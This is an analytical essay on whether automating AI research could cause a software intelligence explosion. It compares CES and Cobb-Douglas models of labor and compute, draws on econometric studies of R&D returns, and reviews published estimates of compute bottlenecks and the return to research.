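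The 2025 paper *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which is equivalent to setting a = 1 in the CES function. The ceiling is then 1, so unlimited labor adds nothing. The paper calls this assumption plausible if compute is the main bottleneck, but adopts it mainly because it simplifies the link between compute growth and the forecast. Taken literally, the assumption implies that a lab could dismiss its researchers without slowing down. It can still work as an approximation if labor and compute keep growing in step, but not for forecasting what happens when labor alone grows very rapidly.

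### A range from 2 to 201

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has directly estimated the maximum research speedup from unlimited coding labor, with a 90% range of 2x to 201x. With a = 0.5, these bounds correspond to ρ = −1 and ρ = −0.13, so the range includes both Epoch AI's position and much of Forethought's.

But the two groups mean different things by unlimited labor. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better coding helps less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck, while better research taste can keep accelerating progress without extra compute. Its ceiling therefore applies to coders, not to the people or AIs who choose the experiments. Forethought's imagined workforce includes superintelligent researchers with excellent taste, so its ceiling applies to everything that thinking can contribute. Research could therefore run 50 times as fast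 under an AI Futures ceiling of 5, but not under a Forethought ceiling of 5.

One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures model also expects labs with vast amounts of labor to shift toward research that needs less compute. The model leaves out this shift, which is part of the reason he adjusts his own forecast toward a somewhat faster takeoff.

### The case for Cobb-Douglas

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR, uses Cobb-Douglas, so it puts no ceiling on how much labor can speed research. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for ρ is −0.15, but the plausible range includes zero, the Cobb-Douglas case. When Kwa asked why the project hadn't chosen zero, it answered that under Cobb-Douglas, unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress even if labor never grew, which it found implausible.

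Forethought's kind of argument about unlimited labor can also be made about unlimited compute. Because the CES function is symmetric, research effort can't exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) when labor is fixed and compute is unlimited. At a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.43, a lab with today's staff and an infinitely powerful computer could work only five times as fast. Kwa thinks such a lab would reach superintelligence in days to weeks, a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times, and could later develop algorithms in months that would otherwise take humans billions of years. His numbers are guesses, but a cap of 5 looks far too low for a lab that could test every idea at full scale at once. This counts against strong complementarity, though not against ρ = −0.15, which would cap the speedup at about 100.

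Kwa also argues that the choice hardly matters for his forecast, in which the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold. With a = 0.5, he is right about a tenfold rise in labor, which gives 2.9 under ρ = −0.15 and 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas. The gap is noticeable for a hundredfold rise, which gives 6.8 and 10. His model also assumes that automation never quite reaches 100%, so this defense applies to the years leading up to full automation but doesn't extend to unlimited labor afterward.

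A formula with no ceiling on research speed can still predict slow progress. METR gives labor between 12% and 35% of the combined exponents on labor and compute. If the exponents add up to 1, a thousandfold rise in labor makes research 2.3 to 11 times as fast. The CES function with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights has a ceiling, yet the same rise in labor makes research 10 times as fast. METR's labor exponent is low partly because it applies to additional workers, who get in each other's way. For workers who think faster, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) puts the labor exponent at 0.55 and the compute exponent at 0.45, and calls anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for either.

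### Why today's speedups can't settle the question

Redwood Research's exponents imply that employees who worked four times as fast would speed up algorithmic research 2.1-fold. A CES function with the same weights gives a 2.0-fold speedup at ρ = −0.2 and a 1.9-fold speedup at ρ = −0.4. No lab can measure its research pace precisely enough to tell these apart, but they imply very different limits when labor is unlimited and compute is fixed. The speedup has no ceiling under Redwood's formula, while the CES function caps it at 54-fold for ρ = −0.2 and 7-fold for ρ = −0.4.

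Data can rule out extreme cases more easily, as Kwa (2026) found in a separate analysis of coding at Anthropic, where code output per contributor rose eightfold. Suppose research needs code and researchers' other work in fixed proportions, and a researcher used to spend half her time on each. Even if coding became instantaneous, she could at most double both, by moving her coding hours to the other work. An eightfold rise in code would then be impossible, unless most of the new code is padding or barely useful. But for σ between 0.5 and 2, her estimated productivity gain stays between 2.75 and 2.91, so the data do little to narrow down σ within that range. The estimates are this close partly by chance, because they are least sensitive to σ when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is near the observed increase.

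A statement by Anthropic shows the same ambiguity at the level of a whole company. In material on its Mythos Preview model, which Redwood Research quotes, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. The observed uplift was apparently fourfold, so doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold. Redwood Research thinks about fivefold would be enough, and estimates that the AI Futures model would require about eightfold.

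Suppose Anthropic is right and the uplift means that employees work 40 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithmic research to go 2.5 times as fast. A Cobb-Douglas function with a labor exponent of 0.25 matches those figures, and so does a CES function with equal weights and ρ = −0.67, which limits the speedup to 2.8-fold however much labor is added. With a thousand times the labor, the Cobb-Douglas function would give a 5.6-fold speedup, while the CES function would still give just under 2.8.

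## What economists have measured in ordinary research and development

Economists have studied the returns to ordinary research for more than half a century, with data on far more firms and years than AI offers. Most of their studies estimate how much research raises a firm's output. Only a few estimate how labor and equipment combine within research, and a ceiling on AI progress depends on that relationship.

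### Research as a kind of capital

The standard framework comes from Griliches (1979, reprinted 1998), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*. He added research to an ordinary production function as one more kind of capital. With Y for a firm's output, Z for its ordinary inputs, such as workers and machines, and S for its stock of research knowledge, a simple version is:

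Y = Z S^γ

The exponent γ is the elasticity of output with respect to the research stock. Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so economists build S from past spending. Each year's stock is what remains of last year's after depreciation at a rate d, plus the year's new research spending:

S(t) = (1 − d) S(t−1) + spending(t)

A firm's knowledge loses value because rivals learn it and better products replace it. Most economists set d, the rate of this loss, at 15% a year. At that rate, a firm that spends $100 million on research every year ends up with a knowledge stock of 100/0.15, or about $670 million.

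*Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2009) surveyed the resulting estimates of γ, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.25 and centered on about 0.08. At that value, doubling the research stock raises output by 5.7%. An extra dollar of stock adds γ × Y/S dollars to output every year, or 24 cents if the stock is worth a third of a year's output. This is within the 20–30% range that Hall and colleagues consider most likely for the rate of return. They warn against treating such a return as a scientific constant, because it depends on what the firm and its competitors do.

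The elasticity γ is closely related to the return to research, r. Without depreciation, S is cumulative research effort. If productivity is A = S^γ, it rises at the rate dA/dt = γ R S^(γ−1), and replacing S with A^(1/γ) gives:

dA/dt = γ R A^(1 − 1/γ)

This is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 1/γ, so r = γ. Taken at face value, an elasticity of 0.08 means a β of 12.5, far above even the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the US economy in their working paper. But 0.08 isn't suitable for forecasting AI progress, because it measures how much a firm's own research raises its sales, not how much compute the research saves.

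### Patents as the output

Patents follow from research more directly than sales do. Griliches, in his introduction to the collection *R&D, Patents, and Productivity*, called them "one of the few direct reflections" of research activity. Pakes and Griliches treated a firm's patents as an imperfect indicator of the unobserved growth of its knowledge. In their model, research spending creates knowledge, which leads to patents and, later, to higher productivity.

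Patents come in whole numbers, and many firms get none in a given year. An ordinary regression on logarithms can't handle those firms, since zero has no logarithm. In *Econometric Models for Count Data with an Application to the Patents-R&D Relationship* (1984), Hausman, Hall and Griliches instead modeled the expected number of patents. In the simplest version, the expected number is proportional to research spending raised to some power, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. A firm that can expect half a patent a year will get none in about 61% of years. The Poisson distribution forces the variance to equal the mean, but real patent counts vary more than that, so the economists also used the negative binomial distribution, which allows extra variation. They also compared each firm with itself over time, so that a lasting tendency to patent heavily wouldn't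 be mistaken for productive research.

The choice of how to measure research output can change the conclusion. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* measures output by the patents that the US patent office granted to foreign establishments, and finds that a country's research productivity rises in proportion to the stock of ideas it has already produced. In Jones's equation that means β = 0, which is Romer's original assumption. Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity as the output and got a high β. Both results can be right if later patents add less to productivity than earlier ones did.

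Crépon, Duguet and Mairesse (1998) linked research, innovation and productivity in a system of three equations. The first predicts whether a firm does research, and how much, from characteristics such as its size and its market. The second predicts innovation, measured by patents or by sales of new products, from that research. The third predicts productivity from innovation and ordinary inputs. Estimating the equations together corrects for the fact that firms doing research are not a random sample, since they presumably expected it to be profitable. It also lets economists use the amount of research predicted by a firm's circumstances, which excludes any extra research the firm did because business was going well. This works only if some of those circumstances affect research without affecting innovation or productivity in any other way, and it would be hard to name one that does so for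 AI companies.

### Why the estimates are fragile

Research raises a firm's sales, which then help fund more research. Griliches warned that an economist who ignores this may mistake the effect of output on research for the effect of research on output. Some studies in Hall and colleagues' survey find higher elasticities when they use the research stock at the end of the year instead of the beginning, as expected if this year's sales fund this year's research. Economists try to correct for this with input prices or past inputs, but the estimates often become very imprecise. The problem is severe for AI labs, because a lab with a successful model can raise more money and buy more compute.

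The delay between research and its payoff is also hard to measure, with estimates ranging from little more than a year to 20 years. Firms' research spending changes so little from year to year that a regression can't separate the effects of one year's research from another's. The rate at which research depreciates is equally uncertain. One study that inferred it from stock-market values got 15% a year for pharmaceuticals and 36% for electrical products.

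The depreciation rate d hardly affects estimates of γ. If spending grows at a steady rate g, the stock is roughly spending/(g + d), so changing d multiplies the whole series by a constant and doesn't affect its percentage changes. Estimates of the rate of return are much more sensitive to depreciation. Many studies ignore it, so their estimate is only g/(g + d) times the true gross return. With 5% growth and 15% depreciation, the true gross return is four times the estimate.

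AI labs differ from ordinary firms because their research spending grows so fast. With 15% annual depreciation, the current year's spending makes up 19% of the research stock at a firm whose spending grows 5% a year, but 72% at a lab that triples its spending every year. Raising depreciation to 36% only increases the lab's share to 79%, so an error in the depreciation rate would do little harm. A one-year error in the delay before spending takes effect changes the relevant input threefold, which is harmless only while growth stays steady.

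Research also spills over from one firm to another. In Griliches's model, a firm's output depends on both its own research stock and the industry's total. If the elasticities are 0.08 and 0.05, a firm that doubles its own research raises its output by 5.7%, and each firm's output rises by 9.4% when all of them double their research. Firm-level data therefore miss part of the benefit, and case studies suggest that this part is large. Mansfield and colleagues examined 17 industrial innovations and found a median return of 25% to the innovator and 56% to society, though successful innovations tend to be overrepresented in such studies. Spillovers can also be negative, as when a new product mostly takes customers from a rival.

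An analyst comparing AI labs could easily credit a lab's own inputs with progress that came from ideas it borrowed. Labs learn from each other's papers and hire each other's staff, and their inputs have all grown quickly at the same time.

Patents vary enormously in value, so a count can rise while the flow of important ideas falls. One remedy is to count only the patents that score highest on a measure of how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. This works for older patents but not for recent ones, because the later patents must already exist. It would also miss most of what an AI lab keeps secret.

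Prices distort the measurements on both sides of the equation. Griliches imagines a more sensitive photographic film that costs no more to make than the old one. If a government agency invented it and licensed it freely, the film would sell at the old price and measured productivity wouldn't change. If a monopolist sold it and could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, measured productivity would rise about 50-fold. The effect also appears in real data. Griliches later estimated a 35.7% return to research across US industries, but the estimate fell to 13.4% when he excluded the computer industry, the only one whose official prices accounted for better quality.

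To measure research input, economists need a price index that adjusts research spending for changes in prices. Hall and colleagues report that the choice of index makes little difference in practice. That is reassuring for industries where research costs mostly follow wages, but less so for AI labs, which spend more on compute than on staff, because the amount of compute a dollar buys changes every year. Griliches pointed out that even a good index would miss changes in the real cost of research caused by technological breakthroughs. This omission would be serious in AI, where better algorithms make many experiments cheaper.

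### Why curvature is hard to see

The same shortage of good prices explains why economists know so little about σ inside research. Firms that face similar prices choose similar mixes of inputs, and near the usual mix, functions with very different values of σ give almost the same output. For a lab with twice the usual ratio of compute to labor, a CES function with equal weights and σ = 0.71 predicts research effort only 2.4% lower than Cobb-Douglas does, a difference too small to detect with any existing measure of research output.

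The choice of inputs gives better evidence of how easily compute and labor substitute for each other. When compute's relative price halves, the ratio of compute to labor doubles under Cobb-Douglas but rises only 1.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.71. Griliches therefore recommended estimating substitution from the demand for inputs, as Whitfill and Wu did for AI labs. This method requires the right price for each input, and he called finding those prices feasible but very difficult.

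### Research capital in the US economy

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, fitted a CES function for US research from 1968 to 2019 together with an equation for the relative cost of its two inputs, labor and capital. They used patent applications as the output and counted scientists, engineers and people in similar occupations as labor. They built the capital stock from official figures for research investment, assuming 15% depreciation.

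Their preferred estimates of σ are 0.76 and 0.79, both clearly below 1, so capital and labor are complements. They use this result to reinterpret Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find, arguing that research is short of capital. The measured capital stock grew faster than the research workforce, at 3.4% a year against 2.1%, but after they adjust for changes in the productivity of each input, capital grew more slowly than labor.

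That allowance is also the weak point. Suppose capital's share of research costs falls while the amount of capital per researcher rises. The reason could be that σ is below 1, or that σ is above 1 and capital has become much less productive relative to labor. No data on quantities and costs can separate these explanations unless the economist assumes something about the path of productivity. Growiec and colleagues tried several assumptions:

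| Assumed path of productivity | Estimated σ |
|---|---|
| Steady growth for both inputs | 0.74 |
| Labor's growth may speed up or slow down, capital's productivity is constant | 2.53 |
| Growth of both may speed up or slow down | 0.99 |
| Steady growth for labor, a long wave for capital | 0.76–0.79 |

The wave fits the data much better than the alternatives. Estimates of σ are also below 1 in most versions that use other measures of output, at about 0.6 with total factor productivity and 0.5 to 0.8 with influential patents. However, the series has only 52 yearly observations, and a flexible wave can fit many short series.

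A larger doubt is what the capital stock measures. Growiec and colleagues describe it as laboratories, telescopes and computers. But in the US national accounts, research investment is mostly the cost of doing research, including researchers' salaries. Their capital stock therefore seems closer to Griliches's stock of past research than to a stock of equipment. If so, the low σ means that new research depends heavily on earlier research, and it is little evidence about whether scientists could manage with fewer machines.

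### Compute in image recognition

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, report that capital equipment and software made up about 4% of US academic research spending, about 6% in science and engineering, and 15% in physics. Labor doesn't get all the rest, since universities also pay for materials and overhead. But even if labor's share of all US research spending is only about 70%, it is much larger than in an AI lab, where compute gets roughly 70% of the combined budget for labor and compute.

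Besiroglu and colleagues asked whether research that uses deep learning depends more on capital. They collected 151 image-recognition models published from 2012 to 2021, along with the compute used for each. They measured output as each model's improvement over the baseline models researchers used at the time. To measure labor, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records. The network condensed those records into a single number per paper, which they call human capital.

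In the two versions that pool all the data, the elasticity of progress is 0.15 to 0.18 for compute and 0.28 to 0.30 for human capital. With a Cobb-Douglas function for research effort, these elasticities correspond to a compute weight, a, of 0.34 to 0.37 and a parallelization exponent, λ, of 0.42 to 0.47, so doubling both inputs would speed up progress by less than 40%. Across all versions, compute's weight ranges from 0.29 to 0.44, well above its share in most academic fields.

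Their estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, which would mean no ceiling. These estimates come from AI research, but the labor measure is not reliable enough to make them the best available evidence.

The human-capital number has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. If true research ability is the square of that number, the elasticity on human capital halves, and compute's weight rises from 0.34 to 0.51. A similar change of scale would also shift the estimate of σ.

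The compute figures are also flawed because they cover the training of each published model but not the experiments that led to it. Larger networks recognize images better even with unchanged algorithms, so part of compute's elasticity probably reflects bigger models rather than better research.

Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if deep learning made all US research this dependent on capital, productivity growth would rise from its long-run average of 1.2% a year to between 2.1% and 2.4%. A growing economy can keep buying capital, and research that relies more on capital benefits more from it. If compute is fixed, the effect reverses, because a higher compute weight lowers the ceiling.

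### Borrowing an estimate for an AI lab

The ceiling depends on both a and σ, so a modeler who borrows only one of them can get a very different answer from one who borrows both:

| Source of the estimates | Weight on capital or compute | σ | Ceiling on research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and colleagues, weight assumed | 0.33 | 0.79 | 67 |
| Growiec and colleagues, weight estimated | 0.42 | 0.76 | 16 |
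| Their σ, with the weight from AI lab budgets | 0.70 | 0.76–0.79 | 3–4 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.34–0.37 | about 1 | none |

The third row is the most relevant if σ is the same in AI labs as in US research generally, but there is no strong reason to think it is. Forethought's point about smaller experiments also applies here, since researchers can't easily scale down a drug trial or a telescope.

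Better statistics can make up for only some of the missing data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods from naive approaches and linear regression to maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference, matches them to the data available, and includes case studies of software and other fields. With only two growth rates, an analyst can divide one by the other to get r, as in the estimates for Moore's law. With yearly data, a regression or a likelihood model can also give a margin of error. Bayesian inference starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data, which suits a field with a handful of labs and a few years of records. But if the data barely distinguish one σ from another, the final range will be much like the starting one, and an analyst whose starting range came from US patents will end up close to 0.8.

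Comparing AI labs that face different prices would be more informative about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Chinese developers probably pay more for chips relative to engineers than American ones do. If labor and compute are complements, Chinese developers should spend a larger share of their budgets on compute. The available figures fit that prediction, with higher compute shares at MiniMax and Z.ai than at Anthropic. This evidence is weak because it covers only three companies, which differ greatly in size and use different accounting. The same comparison across more labs, using actual chip prices and salaries, would test σ more directly than any estimate from patents or factories.

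## When better software supplies the research labor

The CES function gives research effort for given amounts of labor and compute at one moment, so even exact values of a and σ would not show whether AI progress speeds up over time. Once AI systems do the research, each software improvement adds labor but also makes the next improvement harder to find.

Suppose software efficiency doubles, so a lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights and λ = 1, doubling labor while compute stays fixed makes research 1.41 times as fast. The next doubling of efficiency therefore arrives sooner than the last one did if it takes less than 1.41 times as much research, and later if it takes more. How much research it takes depends on the difficulty exponent, β.

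### Conditions for lasting acceleration

Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of AI researchers, L, by multiplying software efficiency, A, by inference compute and dividing by the compute that one copy needs. If inference compute is fixed, L rises in proportion to A. Their calculation assumes that AI can do all the research, whereas Tadepalli also models tasks that only humans can do. It also treats progress as more copies rather than smarter ones. For that reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion, and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

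Choose units in which A, L and K all equal 1 when the loop starts, and keep K there. Putting the CES function into Jones's equation gives:

g_A = δ [a + (1 − a) A^ρ]^(λ/ρ) A^(−β)

Now let A rise by 1%. Labor also rises by 1%, which raises research effort by e%, where e is labor's elasticity, and speeds up progress by λe%. Harder ideas slow progress by β%. Growth therefore accelerates as long as:

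λe > β

Cunningham and colleagues express this as an elasticity: acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%.

Labor's elasticity is labor's share of the bracket:

e = (1 − a) A^ρ / [a + (1 − a) A^ρ]

At the start, e equals 1 − a whatever the elasticity of substitution is. As labor grows, σ determines where e goes:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor's elasticity as L grows | Condition for lasting acceleration |
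|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | rises toward 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | stays at 1 − a | (1 − a)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | falls toward 0 | β < 0 |

Whitfill and Wu derive the same conditions and consider a negative β fairly implausible. Their two estimates of σ don't determine which row applies.

With compute fixed, software progress accelerates only if the return to research, r = λ/β, is high enough. If labor and compute are substitutes, r has to exceed 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, it has to exceed 1/(1 − a), where a is compute's weight. That threshold is 2 if a is 0.5 and about 3.3 if a is 0.7. If labor and compute are complements, no positive r is high enough.

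These conditions apply to the long run, and early progress can be misleading. With σ = 2, a = 0.7, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, which satisfy the condition for substitutes, labor's elasticity starts at only 0.3, so progress first slows to 84% of its starting rate. It begins to accelerate only after software has improved more than fivefold.

When σ is 1 or higher and the condition holds, the equation makes A infinite after a finite time. A can't become infinite in a real system, so r has to fall at some point, but the model doesn't determine when.

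### Temporary acceleration with complements

A σ below 1 rules out lasting acceleration, but progress can still speed up for a while. It does so at first whenever (1 − a)λ is greater than β, and it peaks when labor's elasticity has fallen to β/λ. With a = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.3, the results are:

| ρ | Peak growth rate, relative to the start | Software gain at the peak | Software gain when growth is back at its starting rate |
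|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.2× | 8× | 90× |
| −0.2 | 1.5× | 69× | 8,100× |
| −0.1 | 2.3× | 4,800× | 66 million× |

Suppose software efficiency doubles every month at the start. With ρ = −0.2, progress speeds up for a little less than five months before compute ends the acceleration, and it returns to its starting rate after about ten months. By then, efficiency has doubled 13 times, compared with ten if the growth rate had stayed constant.

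The example depends heavily on a. If a is 0.7, the rough figure from lab budgets, labor's elasticity starts at 0.3. That only equals β, so progress slows from the beginning for every negative ρ.

A large initial jump in labor also leaves less room for later acceleration. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, if automation immediately multiplies a lab's labor by 900, research becomes about ten times as fast. But labor's elasticity is then only 0.2, so growth slows from that point on.

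### How Eth and Davidson estimate the return to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, explains the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The infinite series of doubling times then sums to eight months, when progress in the toy model becomes infinite.

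The toy model has no experiment compute, so its threshold is r = 1. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the fifth takes less than five days.

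For evidence on r, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's comparisons of efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give the image recognition estimate the most weight of these, though its 90% range for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate measures how efficiently models train, whereas the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how efficiently models run. It also leaves out improvements made after the main training run and new capabilities, each of which might double r, so Eth and Davidson raise it to a best guess of 1 to 4.

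All of this progress happened while compute was growing quickly, which let researchers run more experiments and may have made easy discoveries possible at each new scale of hardware. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. They don't derive the reduction from a production function, but it matches Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5, which halves the effective return. With a = 0.7, the same calculation would give 0.3 to 1.2, mostly in the range where progress slows down.

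They also discuss the months it takes to train a new model, which could hold up the loop even if r is high enough. They answer that a lab could use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

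Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that the software loop alone accelerates progress at about 50%, if humans don't slow it down.

### A simulation with an upper limit on software

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated how far and how fast the loop would go. They put a Cobb-Douglas function inside Jones's equation, held compute fixed and made labor proportional to software. They also gave software an upper limit. The return falls by a constant amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit.

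What they call r already includes labor's weight, so it equals (1 − a)λ/β and the threshold is 1. Their median of 1.2 corresponds to a = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which makes λ/β equal to 2.4. They arrived at 1.2 by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting point, image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
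| Fine-tuning and other improvements after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore | 1.7 |
| Easy gains used up before full automation | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgments, and several change the estimate by more than the distance between 1.2 and the threshold.

The simulation starts with the same 900-fold increase in cognitive labor that Forethought's interviewers had asked researchers to imagine. Davidson and Houlden drew four quantities at random many times over:

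| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, including labor's weight | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace from one doubling of parallel labor, (1 − a)λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any gain as useful as having twice as many copies. At the median, full automation cuts the doubling time to 11 days. After that, the loop makes each doubling only about 3% shorter than the one before. Acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the limit, when the return has fallen to 1.

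In 57% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten years' worth. A "year's worth" is the progress that software and compute together produce in a year at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so three years' worth in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as it recently has.

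The assumed initial speedup accounts for almost all of these one-year results. Its distribution gives a 60% chance of a speedup of at least six and a 17% chance of at least 20, the speedup needed for ten years' worth of progress. A lab that kept its initial speedup constant would have nearly the same odds as in the full simulation. The loop matters more over short periods. Three years' worth of progress took four months or less in 41% of the runs, but with a constant speedup this would happen only 21% of the time.

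Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which labs have to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, and the results barely changed. In another version, where AI sped up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year rose to 32%, partly because they used a higher return and a more distant limit. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the distance to the limit is especially uncertain.

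### The threefold cut for fixed compute

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses counts of published papers to measure research effort in three areas of AI. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1, but the ranges for image recognition and reinforcement learning extend below 1.

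In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) applied these estimates to full automation, assuming no other bottleneck appeared. They averaged the estimates for the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

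That calculation leaves out experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill point out that under Cobb-Douglas, fixed compute multiplies the return by 1 − a, where a is the exponent on compute. They estimate a at about two thirds from OpenAI's spending, so the return falls to a third of its previous value and all their central estimates drop below 1. This correction reverses Chan and colleagues' result. Each doubling would take 46% longer than the one before, and the third alone would take more than nine months.

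A second estimate by Ho and Whitfill uses lab data instead of papers. They estimate that at OpenAI after late 2022, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency threefold. With a weight of two thirds on compute and one third on staff, research effort grew 3.2-fold a year, so r is about 0.96. If compute is fixed, only the one-third weight on staff applies, and the effective return is about 0.3.

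The lab data probably understate r, because labs also use ideas from academia, where inputs have likely grown more slowly. But the error would have to be large for r to reach 3, the value that acceleration requires at a = 2/3. The total research input behind the tripling would have to have grown by only 44% a year.

The cut also matters for Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Their two adjustments for fixed compute lower the return from 4 to 1.7, a reduction of 58%. Using a threefold cut (67%) instead would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.9, so the median case would slow down from the start. Ho and Whitfill's correction therefore requires only slightly more weight on compute than Davidson and Houlden give it.

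Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that several of their inputs are weak. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to believe. They think the ratio λ/β may be more reliable than either exponent, but doubt that a model made for economies growing a few percent a year applies when research labor grows by orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues add that some software improvements may have worked only because compute was rising. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. If such cases are common, r with compute fixed is lower than estimates based on past data. It would be higher if better software reduced the compute needed for experiments.

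### If hardware improves too

AI progress could accelerate even if the software loop can't sustain acceleration alone, because AI can also help design and make chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated* gives a 65% chance that better chip design could sustain acceleration by itself and an 80% chance that chip production could, though chip production would also need robots. The loops reinforce one another, so their combined return can exceed 1 even if no single loop's return does.

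*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the economy. Higher output pays for more research, and advances in one field help other fields. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The simulation is of little use for predicting the next few months at a lab whose supply of chips is fixed.

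### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data and would now learn more from experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve algorithms. Good researchers tend to attract more chips, but random assignment would keep this from distorting the result. Small differences in budget would give an estimate of a. Very large differences could also show how compute's elasticity changes as compute becomes scarce, providing evidence on σ that existing budget data don't.

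Another proposed experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, fixed compute would hold back research less. A third experiment would separate the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms, since an explosion may be less likely if most past gains came from data. The main obstacle is that testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, and few organizations have that much.

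None of these experiments would show how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Jones's equation assumes that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same factor, however large the effort already is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers need ways to divide the work and combine what they learn. In his model, research effort can't exceed what current coordination tools can absorb.

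Those tools improve too, so the limit rises over time. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual conditions for acceleration still apply. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly than that, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

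He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could see the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat others' work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The fixed period matters because a group that works longer also runs into harder problems, which would mix the effects of λ and β in the data.

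## What the compute input should measure

Most models of a software intelligence explosion hold experiment compute, K, constant while software improves, but better software may let the same chips run more experiments. Suppose a lab's research chips can do ten test runs a week, each with 1% of the computing operations in the lab's largest training run, and then software efficiency doubles. If a test only has to produce a model as capable as the old test models, it now needs half the operations, so the lab can do 20 a week. But the lab will probably also use the better software to make its largest model more capable with the same number of operations. If a test has to use 1% of the largest run's operations to be informative, it needs as many operations as before, and the lab can still do only ten a week.

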